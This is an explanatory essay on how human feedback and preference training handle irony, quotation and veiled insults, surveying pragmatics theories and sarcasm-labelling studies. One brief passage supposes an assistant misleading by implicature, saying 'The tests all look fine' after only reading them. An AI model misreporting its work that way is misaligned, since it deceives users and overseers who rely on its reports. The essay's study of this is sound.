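# Whether Human Feedback Can Teach Models What Speakers Mean Rather Than What They Say

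## What separates what is said from what is meant, and where does feedback come in?

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then train them further on human feedback. Raters, who are people or models standing in for them, record which of a model's replies are better or which texts are harmful. People often mean something other than what their words say, so this feedback can teach a model about irony, quotation or disguised insults only as far as raters notice them.

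### Literal meaning and speaker meaning

The literal meaning of an utterance comes from its words and the rules of the language, without any inference about the speaker. Speaker meaning is what the speaker intends the listener to understand. Pragmatics, a branch of linguistics, studies how listeners use context to get from literal meaning to speaker meaning.

The philosopher H. P. Grice was the first to systematically study the gap between what speakers say and what they mean. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and Barb answers, "I have to work." She does not mention the party, yet Alan learns that she is not going. Grice's term for something a speaker conveys without saying it is "implicature." Alan has to infer it from Barb's words, his own question, the assumption that she is answering him, and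 the background knowledge that going to a party is not work. He does this so quickly that he probably does not notice.

An implicature of this kind depends on the conversation around it. If Alan had asked what Barb was doing today, the same sentence would have meant only that she was going to work. A speaker can also take the implicature back without contradicting herself. If Barb adds "But I might be able to leave early", she no longer implies that she will miss the party.

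Verbal irony is a bolder version of the same thing. The speaker says something they do not endorse and expects the listener to notice. The encyclopedia's example is a truck driver in a blizzard who tells his dispatcher that the weather is lovely. If she takes him at his word, she will expect him on time. Sarcasm is verbal irony that criticises a person or thing. Psychologists disagree about exactly what counts as sarcasm, and *Examining the emotional impact of sarcasm using a virtual environment* (Pickering, Thompson and Filik, 2018) also includes "Wow, you did terribly" said to someone who did very well. The critical kind is more common. The paper cites an estimate that friends use irony in about 8% of their conversational turns.

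Three invented examples show the gap in forms that raters have to deal with.

A user types to an assistant: "Wonderful, you deleted my file again." Taken literally, this is praise, but the user means it as a complaint, and very likely as a request to get the file back. Only the first word is ironic, since the assistant really did delete the file. The reader's main clue to the irony is that people are seldom glad to lose their work. That clue can mislead, because the same message could be sincere thanks from someone who has spent the afternoon trying to get rid of a junk file that keeps reappearing.

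Someone writes on social media, "My uncle keeps posting that immigrants are born thieves, and it is a disgusting lie." The writer mentions the hateful claim but does not use it. Using words means asserting or doing something with them, while mentioning words means referring to them, as in quotation. The post is counterspeech, which answers or condemns hateful or false speech and often has to repeat it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compared 1,826 harmful statements with replies written against them and found that the longest run of words a pair shared averaged 3.44 words. They also note that informal writing online often lacks the quotation marks that would signal a mention, and this post has none around the uncle's claim. A reader who takes the whole sentence literally will still understand it, because the condemnation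 is in the words. The mistake comes from reacting to "immigrants are born thieves" on its own. The case is harder if the writer posts only "Oh sure, immigrants are born thieves", because the reader then has to infer the contempt.

The last example is a remark to a colleague: "You're so articulate for someone from that part of town." *Backhanded Compliments* (2018) defines a backhanded compliment as seeming praise that draws a comparison with a negative standard. The words praise the colleague, but the phrase starting with "for" implies that people from there usually speak badly. Because the literal words of this veiled insult are harmless, the speaker can deny it ("I only meant that the schools there are underfunded"). The philosopher Elisabeth Camp argues in *Just saying, just kidding* that such "off record" messages give speakers significant protection, but that others can still hold them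 to account when every reasonable interpretation commits them to the message.

The sarcastic user wants the assistant to recognize the irony, which fails if the assistant misses it. The colleague who makes a backhanded remark, by contrast, may be content for some listeners to miss the insult, as long as the target notices it. A rater who misses it has interpreted the remark the way the colleague could later claim to have meant it.

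### How a judgement reaches a model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Later work builds on this procedure. About 40 contractors supplied the judgements, and the training had three steps.

1. Contractors wrote good replies to prompts, a prompt being the text that a user submits. OpenAI trained the model to imitate these replies, using about 13,000 prompts.
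2. The model produced several replies to each of 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked them, between four and nine at a time. A ranking breaks down into pairs: six pairs from four replies, 36 from nine. Each pair yields a preference label, a record of which of two replies is better. OpenAI fitted a second model, the reward model, to these labels, so that it tends to give the preferred reply of a pair the higher score.
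3. The original model wrote replies to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the model towards replies that score well. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from where it had started.

In the last step, the reward model scores the replies in place of the human raters, so whatever the raters failed to notice in step two is also missing from the scores.

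Preference training means adjusting a language model towards preferred replies. Some methods do this without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, which *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes as a widely adopted alternative, trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Training recipes have also grown longer. Nathan Lambert reports in *Training Overview*, a chapter of his textbook on learning from human feedback, that by 2026 leading models go through many rounds of training, and that some developers train several specialised models and merge them. Much of the newer reinforcement learning relies on automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. It is hard to see how a similar check could determine whether a reply caught a user's sarcasm, so that part of a model's behaviour still depends on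 the judgement of a human or another AI. The balance of human and AI preference labels behind the latest models is unknown, according to Lambert in *Preference Data*.

A preference label carries very little information. Lambert points out that the chosen reply is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Raters sometimes mark how strongly they prefer a reply, on a scale of up to eight points, and some interfaces let them add notes. Developers commonly reduce the scale to a binary choice before training the reward model, and that choice does not include the notes.

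Suppose a user sarcastically thanks a model for deleting a file. One reply is "You're welcome! Anything else to delete?" and the other is "I'm sorry, I'll try to restore it from the last backup." A rater picks the apology, perhaps because they recognised the sarcasm, or perhaps only because they like polite replies that propose a next step. The label is the same in both cases. If both replies take the message as praise and one is better written, the rater has to choose between two misreadings, and the label will favour one of them. The reward also usually applies to the whole reply, so it doesn't identify the sentence that mattered.

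A safety label, by contrast, records whether a text is harmful under written guidelines, without comparing it to a second text. Developers use these labels to train safety classifiers, models that mark text as harmful or harmless, and run the classifiers on users' messages and the assistant's replies. Traditional classifiers learn from thousands of labelled examples, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*.

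*GLiGuard* (2026) describes a classifier whose training data depended heavily on an initial judgment of safe or unsafe. Human raters marked each prompt and each reply as safe or unsafe, and noted whether the reply was a refusal. The developers then used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to sort the unsafe items into 14 categories of harm. Items that a rater had marked safe were automatically categorized as "benign". In a scheme like this, if a rater marks the remark about that part of town as safe, no later labelling step reviews it.

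A small group can make these decisions. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a safety dataset, used an average of twelve raters at any given time over six months, eight with a background in creative writing and four in engineering. They labelled without seeing one another's work, which prevents them from copying each other's mistakes but not from making the same mistake independently.

A newer design relies less on labelled examples. The models described in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reason from written guidelines supplied each time they classify a text, so a developer can revise the guidelines without retraining the model. However, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still perform better, according to OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*.

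### Where implied meaning gets lost

A model can miss implied meaning in the user's message, in a text submitted for a safety label, or in its own reply.

Raters may misread a user's message because they often don't know the user. OpenAI asked its contractors to do their best to infer what the user wanted and to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the rater's interpretation could still differ from what the user intended. Their raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had chosen between two replies at random. This agreement rate measures only consistency, so it can't rule out a shared misreading, such as two raters both taking "Wonderful" at face value.

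Some arrangements avoid this loss by having the same person write the prompt and judge the replies, since that person knows whether the prompt was sarcastic. In an early Anthropic interface that Lambert describes, the rater talks with the model and then chooses between two replies. ChatGPT has also sometimes shown its users two replies to pick from. Lambert notes that it is an open question whether developers should want this arrangement, because such a rater may reward the model for agreeing with them, which risks making it sycophantic.

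People who label text for safety can err in both directions. Someone who judges by the literal words will pass the backhanded compliment as harmless. Someone who reacts to the hateful phrase will mark the post about the uncle as harmful, and a classifier trained on such labels will tend to remove posts by people who argue back. Narrower questions don't solve this problem. OpenAI at first had contractors judge whether a reply was "potentially harmful", then dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. It switched to specific yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply denigrates a protected class, but the rater still has to decide whether the backhanded compliment does that.

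A model's replies can carry implicatures too, though these get less attention. An assistant that calls a business plan "impressive for a beginner" is giving a backhanded compliment, but a rater checking for rudeness may see only the praise. Implicature can also mislead without any false statement. If Alan asks Barb whether she is going to a party and she truthfully answers that she has to work, but she plans to go anyway, she misleads him without lying. Similarly, an assistant asked whether it ran the tests on a program might answer "The tests all look fine" when it has only read them. A rater who checks that sentence for literal truth will find nothing wrong with it.

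### Ability and disposition

An assistant that answers the file complaint with "You're welcome!" may be unable to work out what the user meant. Or it may be able to explain the sarcasm correctly if asked, but still tend to reply to the literal words. A quiz question about the message tests whether the model can infer the meaning, while sending the message and looking at the reply tests whether it acts on that meaning without being asked to interpret it.

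What speakers say can differ from what they mean. *Is the Pope Catholic?* (Yerukola, Vaduguru and colleagues, 2024) gave language models non-literal remarks and judged whether the replies fitted the speaker's true intention. On average, only 50–55% did. Supplying the true intention along with the remark raised the figure to 75% for one model, Mistral-Instruct, so a quarter of its replies still missed an intention it had been given. These models are old, and the percentages should not be taken to describe current ones. The remaining failures also need not reflect a model's disposition, since writing an apt reply is a separate skill. Psycholinguists have long treated comprehension and production as related but separate abilities, and *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) notes that tests of language models often fail to distinguish them.

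The distinction matters for feedback because models can infer some of what people imply before any rater is involved. Yu and colleagues asked models that had only been through pretraining, the text-prediction phase, to explain what speakers in short dialogues meant. Those with seven to eight billion parameters averaged around 6 out of 10. Preference training may therefore partly affect whether models use this ability. Raters with a literal-reading bias, a systematic tendency to judge text by its literal meaning when the speaker meant something else, could in principle train a model to ignore irony that it can explain.

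A model can also make the opposite mistake and read sarcasm into sincere thanks. Anthropic says in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) that it wants the model to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, a user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words, and one who asks for better flow in an essay probably does not want its content changed.

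Whether human feedback can teach a model what speakers mean depends first on how often raters recover that meaning from the text. If their errors are mostly in the same direction, the next question is whether preference training passes those errors on to the model, and whether it damages the model's ability to infer meaning or only its disposition to do so. The last question is whether better labels, or a different use of the existing ones, can restore meaning that the raters never recorded.

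## How do listeners recognise irony, quotation and veiled insult?

When someone says "Lovely weather" to a friend during a storm, the friend knows at once that she is complaining. Philosophers, linguists and psychologists have proposed several explanations of how listeners do this. The explanations differ on what the listener must already know, and so on what a rater would need to know to read the same remark correctly.

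### Irony as an open breach of a rule

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, observed that conversation is usually cooperative, in that people expect each other to contribute what the exchange requires at that stage. He called this the Cooperative Principle and divided it into maxims in four categories. Under Quantity, speakers give as much information as the exchange needs and no more. Under Quality, they do not say what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. Relation has a single maxim, "Be relevant". Under Manner, speakers avoid obscurity and ambiguity, and are brief and orderly.

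Unlike a liar, who hopes that nobody notices, an ironist breaks the Quality maxim so blatantly that the listener cannot suppose she is trying to mislead anyone. Grice called this flouting. In his example, X has betrayed one of A's secrets to a business rival, and A says to people who know about it, "X is a fine friend." They can see that A does not believe this, and A knows that they can see it. Unless the remark is pointless, A must be trying to convey some other, obviously related proposition. The most obvious candidate is the contradictory proposition, that X is not a fine friend.

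"Lovely weather" works the same way. The listener sees the storm, knows that her friend sees it too, rules out a mistake or a lie, and concludes that her friend means the weather is not lovely. According to Grice, she relies on the meaning of the words, the maxims, the context, her background knowledge, and the assumption that both of them have all of this available. The last assumption matters because, if her friend were in a windowless office, the listener could not tell whether the friend was being ironic or just hadn't looked outside.

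Kao and Goodman (2015), in *Let's talk (ironically) about the weather*, object that Grice does not explain in detail how listeners get from the maxims to the right implicature, or why it would ever be rational to say the opposite of the truth. Psychologists have a partial answer to the second objection. Irony changes how negative a criticism feels, though studies disagree about the direction. Pickering and colleagues showed 40 students animated clips of a quizmaster giving feedback to a player, and the students rated his sarcastic criticism as less negative than his literal criticism. Some earlier studies with written scenarios found that sarcastic criticism seemed more negative.

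Popa-Wyatt (2014) also objects that Gricean accounts leave out the speaker's attitude, such as mockery, scorn or teasing. The storm example shows why this omission is serious. If the friend conveyed only that the weather is not lovely, she told the listener something already visible through the window.

### Why "the opposite" is a poor definition

Oprea, Wilson and Magdy (2022) argue in *Should a Chatbot be Sarcastic?* that saying the opposite of what you mean is neither necessary nor sufficient for sarcasm, although many people would define it that way.

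A remark does not have to be literally false to be sarcastic. Someone who says "This was not the best movie ever" about a terrible film is telling the truth, but means a harsher criticism than the words express. In *Irony and relevance*, Sperber and Wilson (1998) discuss a mother who looks at her child's filthy room and says, "I love children who keep their rooms clean." She does love such children, but she is still being ironic.

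Oprea and colleagues use metaphors such as "Time is money" to show that a difference between words and meaning is not sufficient for irony. This is a weak example, since nobody takes "Time is money" to mean its opposite. Sperber and Wilson give a better one. John reaches the semi-final of a tennis tournament, and Mary says, "John was certainly knocked out early." If Peter had predicted an early exit, the remark ironically mocks him. If nobody had expected or wanted John to lose early, the remark does not work as irony, although it is just as false and its opposite is just as obvious.

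A defender of Grice can reply that he never required an ironic speaker to mean the opposite of what she says, only some obviously related proposition, and that he allowed speakers to flout any maxim. The mother flouts Relation, because praise for tidy children is out of place in that room. This reply explains the mother's remark well enough, but not Mary's. Mary's remark flouts Quality whether or not Peter made his prediction, so the maxims cannot explain why the prediction makes such a difference.

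### Echo and quotation

The anthropologist Dan Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson had already proposed an explanation that covers Mary's remark, based on the philosophical distinction between use and mention. In an example from the encyclopedia entry *Echoic Use*, a speaker uses the word "bank" to say where Ian is going, and mentions it to talk about the word itself. Speakers can mention whole thoughts as well as words. *Irony and the Use-Mention Distinction* (Sperber and Wilson, 1981) describes verbal irony as echoic mention, in which the speaker repeats a thought she attributes to someone else, usually without saying so, to show what she thinks of it.

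On this account, the friend at the window who says "Lovely weather" is echoing a thought rather than giving her own view, and showing how foolish that thought looks now. She might be echoing the morning's forecast, whoever said it would be a good day for a picnic, or the general hope for fine weather. Mary's remark works only if Peter has made his prediction, because otherwise she has nothing to echo.

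Sperber and Wilson (1996) later rebuilt the idea within relevance theory, which holds that listeners look for an interpretation worth the effort of understanding it. In *Relevance*, they replace mention with a broader notion. A speaker can use a sentence to describe the world, or to represent another utterance or thought that it resembles. Suppose Peter has lost his wallet at an inn and asks Mary what the innkeeper said. She answers, "I looked for it everywhere." A listener who missed the question would think Mary had done the looking. She could also say, "He has looked for your wallet everywhere. I don't believe him, though." Here too, nothing in the sentence about looking marks it as a report. The resemblance can also be loose, as when Mary sums up a long speech in one line.

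Quotation and irony therefore call for much the same skill, but differ in how much help the speaker gives. In the previous section's post about the uncle, the writer names the source ("My uncle keeps posting") and states an attitude to it ("a disgusting lie"). Readers of "Oh sure, immigrants are born thieves" have to infer both. Yus (2016), following Sperber and Wilson, says the listener has to recognise that the utterance echoes a thought, whose thought it is, and that the speaker rejects it. Researchers have since tested whether language models can tell use from mention, with mixed results.

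Critics have complained that "echo" is too vague, because the source is often hard to identify. If a hope that everyone shares counts as a source, perhaps any remark could be an echo. Sperber and Wilson reply that even repeating someone's words isn't always echoing them. If Peter asks for the salt at dinner and Mary later asks for it in the same words, nobody takes her to be echoing him, because her words make sense as an ordinary request. They also predict from the theory that a speaker can always praise something bad ironically, because people generally want things to go well and she can echo that wish. To blame something good ironically, she needs a specific person who expected or wanted it to go badly. This would explain why ironic criticism is more common than ironic praise.

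The prediction makes the theory testable for ironic blame. The critics have a stronger case on ironic praise. A universal wish is always available as the source of a plainly false compliment, so it is hard to see how any such compliment could count against the theory.

Sperber and Wilson also reject a sharp boundary between ironic and sincere remarks, because attitudes vary by degree. In Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, Mark Antony keeps repeating that Brutus is an honourable man, and each repetition is more ironic than the last. A rater who could only label each repetition as sarcastic or not would have to decide where the sarcasm starts.

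### Pretence

The psychologists Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig offered a rival explanation in *On the pretense theory of irony* (1984). They propose that the ironist pretends to be someone with poor judgement speaking to an uninitiated audience. The real listener has to recognise the pretence to understand the speaker's attitude to that person, that audience and the remark itself.

The friend at the window pretends to be someone foolish enough to admire a storm, talking to someone foolish enough to agree, and the listener laughs at both. This reading includes the scorn missing from Grice's account and fits the exaggerated voice people often use for such remarks.

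Mary's tennis remark is awkward for this theory. She can pretend to be someone who thinks John lost early whether or not anyone ever thought so, but the joke works only if somebody did. Clark and Gerrig's supporters could answer that the pretence needs a recognisable target, and that nobody would recognise a fool who doesn't resemble anyone. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory depend on a thought the listener can attribute to someone, which is the central idea of the echoic account. Wilson (2006), in *The pragmatics of verbal irony*, notes that people have sometimes seen the two approaches as indistinguishable and that several theorists have combined them.

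Oprea and colleagues think that neither approach singles out sarcasm, and prefer Akira Utsumi's implicit display theory. On this theory, sarcasm requires that the speaker expected something, that the expectation failed, and that she feels negatively about the failure. A sarcastic remark alludes to the expectation, is insincere, and hints at the feeling. Breaking any pragmatic rule can count as insincerity, so the mother's remark about tidy children qualifies even though it is true. Utsumi also considers a remark more sarcastic the more of these elements it has.

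To study what people associate with sarcasm, Oprea and colleagues generated replies to short social media posts and asked people to rate them. Some replies were insincere, some contained emotional markers such as "Yay!", and some had both features. Both features were crucial for making the sarcasm recognisable. All of these replies alluded to the failed expectation, so the comparison doesn't show how much readers rely on that allusion. The result still suggests that deadpan sarcasm is harder to recognise. If someone writes "Lovely weather" during a storm, without an exclamation mark or a "Yay!", readers have very little besides the storm itself to tell them the remark is sarcastic.

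### How a veiled insult works

Grice's first example of an implicature is a veiled insult. A asks B how their friend C is getting on in his new job at a bank. B replies that C is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and "hasn't been to prison yet". A can work out the insult as follows.

1. The remark about prison looks irrelevant, but B shows no sign of refusing to cooperate.
2. It would be relevant if B thought that C was potentially dishonest.
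3. B knows that A is able to work this out, and has done nothing to stop him.
4. So B implies that C is potentially dishonest.

The second step needs a premise B never states, which is that people who work in banks have opportunities to steal. A supplies it from what they both know. Everything B said is true, since C has not been to prison.

Most readers can supply the premise in this example, but often they can't. Suppose someone says of a colleague, "He'd know about that, he spent three years on Mill Road." People from the town know that the only building on Mill Road is the prison. Everyone else thinks he just lived there. The remark about being articulate "for someone from that part of town" is easier for a stranger because it clearly makes a comparison, while there is no sign in the Mill Road sentence that anything is missing.

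Grice describes two adults who are deliberately obscure in front of a child so that they understand each other but the child does not. Someone making a veiled insult can divide an audience in the same way, so that the target and a few insiders understand it but moderators or bystanders do not.

Speakers can deny a veiled insult because they can cancel an implicature and because its content is often indeterminate. Grice lists a second thing B might have meant, that C's colleagues are treacherous, and B can retreat to that reading if A objects. B still has to explain why prison came up at all. "I only meant that he hasn't been to prison" would leave the remark as irrelevant as before, and A would have no reason to accept it. A careful insulter therefore picks words that have a plausible second explanation. This vagueness would spoil most messages, but here it protects the speaker, and the intended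 audience still understands the insult.

### The storm in numbers

None of these accounts specifies how strong the evidence for a non-literal reading has to be, but Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in light of evidence, gives a way to calculate it. As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose that the weather is always either lovely or terrible, and that people say "Lovely weather" with probability 0.8 when it is lovely and, as a joke, with probability 0.1 when it is terrible.

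The listener at the window is almost certain that there is a storm. Before her friend speaks, she gives lovely weather a probability of 0.02, perhaps to allow for the chance that her friend enjoys storms. The probability of the literal reading after the remark is

(0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.016 / 0.114 ≈ 14%.

The words raise the probability of lovely weather from 2% to 14%, but the storm is stronger evidence, so the ironic reading is much more likely.

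Now suppose someone reads the same two words in a text message and has no idea what the weather is like where the sender is. The prior is 0.5, and the literal reading gets

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.45 ≈ 89%.

This reader reasons correctly, using the same rule and the same knowledge of how people talk, but she will be wrong about every ironic sender. With these figures, the literal reading becomes more probable once the prior for lovely weather exceeds one in nine. A rater who sees a single message without its conversation is in a similar position.

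Knowing the speaker helps, though less than knowing the weather. If the sender is habitually sarcastic and says "Lovely weather" half the time when it is terrible, the probability of the literal reading drops from 89% to about 62% for a reader who doesn't know the weather, so the literal reading is still the better guess.

### Models that derive the probabilities

The figures 0.8 and 0.1 were arbitrary. In 2012, Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced the Rational Speech Act framework, which attempts to derive such numbers from the assumption that speakers choose their words sensibly. *(RSA)^2* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework as having three layers.

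1. A literal listener rules out every meaning that the words do not literally fit, and keeps her prior beliefs about the rest: L₀(m | u) ∝ [m fits u] × P(m), where m is a meaning and u an utterance.
2. A pragmatic speaker prefers utterances from which the literal listener would recover the intended meaning: S₁(u | m) ∝ L₀(m | u)^α × P(u). The number α sets how strongly she prefers the informative ones.
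3. A pragmatic listener reasons backwards from the utterance to the meaning that would have led such a speaker to choose it: L₁(m | u) ∝ S₁(u | m) × P(m).

The last line is Bayes' rule again. This method works well for many implicatures but fails for irony. A literal listener who hears that the weather is amazing considers only amazing weather, so a speaker who wanted to convey a storm would never choose those words. In the calculation above, this means replacing 0.1 with zero. The literal reading then gets 100%, however hard it is raining. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues prove more generally that a basic model of this kind gives zero probability to any meaning that the words do not literally fit.

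In Kao and Goodman's model, a speaker who mentions the weather may want to convey how she feels about it. Her feeling has two dimensions, valence (whether it is pleasant) and arousal (how strong it is), and the listener has to infer which of these she is addressing. With valence alone, the model produces exaggeration but no irony. Once arousal is added, "The weather is amazing" carries some true information even in a storm, because amazing and terrible weather both provoke strong feelings. The listener concludes that the speaker feels strongly, sees the storm, and infers that the feeling is displeasure.

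Two experiments used nine photographs of weather to test the model. In one, 49 people judged how someone looking at each view would rate the weather and feel about it, and their answers supplied the model's priors. In another, 59 people saw the same photographs with a remark, from "The weather is terrible" to "The weather is amazing", and judged what the speaker really thought.

| Model | Correlation with people's judgements of the weather | Correlation with people's judgements of whether the speaker was pleased |
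|---|---|---|
| Takes the words literally | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Ignores the words and uses only the photograph | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Valence only | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Valence and arousal | 0.86 | 0.96 |

The full model does best, although Kao and Goodman fitted three of its parameters to the same judgements. The more striking result is in the second row, where a model that uses only the photograph matches people's interpretations much more closely than one that takes the speaker's words literally. Weather is an unusually favourable case because one picture shows nearly everything relevant, which is true of few other subjects of sarcasm.

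Kao and Goodman concede that their model leaves out the intuitions behind echo and pretence. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues add the practical objection that somebody has to specify the speaker's possible motives afresh for each setting. In their example, a teacher says of a pupil who did badly in an entrance exam, "This one is really sharp." The teacher may be frustrated, joking, or testing whether the principal is paying attention, and a listener can understand the remark without knowing which.

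Their own version has the listener infer the speaker's rhetorical strategy, such as literal speech, irony or hyperbole. Each strategy has its own rule linking words to meanings, so that under irony, "amazing" in a blizzard fits terrible weather. The listener then averages over the strategies according to how probable each one is, given the words and the context:

L₁(m | c, u) = Σᵣ L₁(m | c, u, r) × P(r | c, u),

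where c is the context and r the strategy. On Kao and Goodman's weather data, the resulting interpretations differ from people's by 0.123 on average, against 0.128 for the model based on feelings, so the two are practically tied.

The last term, the probability that the speaker is being ironic, is a problem because the formula takes it as an input, when recognising irony was the original task. For the weather data, Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues used people's ratings of how ironic each remark was. When they had a small language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, estimate the probability instead, it did well on ironic scenes but badly on sincere ones, where it gave literal speech an average probability of only 0.55. In their best-performing version, the probability of the correct meaning rose from 0.48 to more than 0.8 on the ironic scenes but fell from 0.95 to 0.77 on the sincere ones. They attribute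 the loss to that estimate rather than to the rest of the framework, which is fair, but knowing how to interpret irony is little help to a listener who cannot tell when to suspect it. The weather version also defines irony as describing the weather as the opposite of how it looks, which would exclude the mother's remark about tidy rooms.

### What the listener has to know

For both Grice and the Rational Speech Act models, a listener who hears an ironic remark about the weather has to know what the weather is like. For Grice, she also has to know that the speaker knows. Kao and Goodman add that she has to know how people tend to feel about such weather, and Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues add how likely a speaker is to be ironic about it. In the echoic account, she has to recognise the thought the speaker is echoing, its source, and the speaker's attitude to it. In the pretence account, she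 has to recognise what kind of fool the speaker is pretending to be, and that the speaker doesn't share the fool's opinion. To recognise a veiled insult, she needs the unstated premise.

In the previous section's example, a user tells an assistant, "Wonderful, you deleted my file again." To tell whether this is ironic, a reader needs to know whether the user wanted the file. That isn't in the sentence, but the rest of the conversation may contain evidence of it. If the assistant had earlier announced, "All done, your folder is nice and tidy!", the user would have a thought to echo. A previous complaint about lost work would reveal the user's attitude.

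## How often do readers see the sarcasm an author intended?

A reader who lacks the background to a sarcastic remark can take it literally without noticing the mistake. To count such misreadings, researchers need two labels for the same text. The intended label is the author's judgment of whether the text is sarcastic, and the perceived label is the readers' judgment. Most sarcasm datasets contain only one of these labels.

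### Asking the authors

For *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users for links to one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets of their own. The users also had to explain in full sentences why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rephrase it without the sarcasm.

One contributor thanked a writer in a tweet for being so entertaining at a book signing, and added, "You did not disappoint!" According to the explanation, the writer had berated the contributor there for supposedly lying about having to catch a flight to Singapore. In the literal version, the contributor offers proof of the trip and complains of being embarrassed in front of a large audience. The original tweet mentions catching the flight, but only someone who had been in the room would recognise the reproach.

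Oprea and Magdy rejected tweets less than 48 hours old, tweets of fewer than five words, and survey responses completed in under three minutes. A trained linguist then read every sarcastic tweet with its explanation and removed those whose explanation was unclear or did not justify the label. This left 777 sarcastic and 3,707 non-sarcastic tweets from 1,236 responses. The linguist judged that 324 of the sarcastic tweets criticised an addressee. The others included irony without an obvious target, satire, exaggeration and rhetorical questions, so "sarcastic" in this dataset means roughly verbal irony in general.

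The screening removed more than a third of the sarcastic tweets but only one of the sincere ones. Authors did not have to explain why a sincere tweet was sincere, so nobody could check those labels in the same way. Some apparent rater mistakes in this dataset may therefore be cases where authors mislabelled their own tweets.

### What the raters saw

Three raters from a crowdsourcing site labelled each tweet in the test set, and the majority vote became the perceived label. Earlier studies had found that gender and country influence what people count as sarcasm, so Oprea and Magdy chose raters who shared both.

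| | Raters: sarcastic | Raters: not sarcastic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author: sarcastic | 61 | 26 | 87 |
| Author: not sarcastic | 50 | 322 | 372 |
| Total | 111 | 348 | 459 |

(Oprea and Magdy set aside a fifth of the dataset for testing, which should come to nearly 900 tweets, but their table covers only 459.)

Recall is the share of the intended sarcasm that the raters found, 61 / 87 ≈ 70%. Precision is the share of their "sarcastic" labels that matched the author's, 61 / 111 ≈ 55%. The F-score combines the two and is high only if both are high:

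F = 2 × 0.55 × 0.70 / (0.55 + 0.70) ≈ 0.62.

So the raters missed three sarcastic tweets in ten, and when they did see sarcasm, they were wrong almost half the time.

Raw agreement makes the same raters look much better. The three raters' vote matched the author's label on 61 + 322 = 383 of the 459 tweets, or 83%. But the authors had marked 372 of the tweets as sincere, so someone who called every tweet sincere would have agreed with them 81% of the time, on only eleven fewer tweets than the raters did.

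Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if the raters had assigned their 111 "sarcastic" labels at random. Both labels would then be "sarcastic" for (87/459) × (111/459) ≈ 4.6% of the tweets and "not sarcastic" for (372/459) × (348/459) ≈ 61.4%, for a total of 66%. Kappa is therefore (0.834 − 0.660) / (1 − 0.660) ≈ 0.51, compared with zero for someone who labels every tweet "not sarcastic".

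Precision depends on how common sarcasm is, which the survey largely fixed by asking for one sarcastic tweet in four. The raters saw sarcasm in 50 of the 372 sincere tweets, or 13%. If only 8% of the tweets had been ironic, which is the estimate for conversation between friends, precision would have fallen to about 31% at the same error rates. Recall does not depend on how common sarcasm is, so the 70% figure is safer to apply to other settings.

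The raters used the label "sarcastic" more often than the authors did, 111 times against 87, so these errors do not amount to a bias toward literal reading. The raters were more likely to misread a sarcastic tweet than a sincere one, but sincere tweets were so much more common that the false alarms outnumbered the misses. However, these raters knew they were supposed to look for sarcasm. A rater comparing two replies from an assistant, or checking a post for threats, has no such cue and may well notice less of it.

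Readers' age and whether English is their first language also affect how well they recognise an author's sarcasm, as Oprea and Magdy found in *The Effect of Sociocultural Variables on Sarcasm Communication Online* (2020).

Even readers who know the situation can misjudge whether an author meant to be sarcastic. In *The Difficult Case of Intended and Perceived Sarcasm*, Jang and Frassinelli (2025) analysed 7,036 replies that people had written to short everyday scenarios. The speakers rated how sarcastic their own replies were from 1 to 6, and four to six observers per speaker rated them on the same scale. In one scenario, a friend who once spent half a year in Japan brings up Japanese customs at every meal. One speaker answered, "That's cool to hear!" The speaker rated this 1 for sarcasm, and the observers rated it 6. In another, a friend asks about the plan for a date, and the speaker replies,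 "We're going for Malaysian and then a gig." The speaker rated this 6, but it reads like a plain answer, and the observers rated it 1.

The observers' ratings were closer to the speaker's when the speaker's sarcasm and annoyance went together, and closer still if the observers had also recognised the annoyance. When the two did not go together, as with the cheerful remark about the gig, recognising the speaker's level of annoyance did not help. This is a correlation in a single dataset, and annoyance is only one reason for being sarcastic. Still, the pattern fits theories that irony expresses an attitude, since an observer who detects no such attitude has less reason to suspect irony.

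### Hashtags and "/s"

Surveying authors is slow, and researchers have more often relied on signals that authors leave in the text. Twitter users sometimes add #sarcasm or #irony, and Reddit users end a sarcastic comment with "/s". A program can collect millions of such posts, label them sarcastic, and label posts without the signal as not sarcastic. Because the signal comes from the author, these labels appear to show what the author intended.

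Oprea and Magdy give several reasons to doubt that tags reliably identify sarcasm. A tag can be the topic of a post, as in "#sarcasm annoys me!" Some datasets also count tags such as #politics, or every post from certain accounts, as evidence of sarcasm. A missing tag is weak evidence of sincerity, since none of the 777 sarcastic tweets in *iSarcasm* contained #sarcasm or any of the other tags commonly used to label it.

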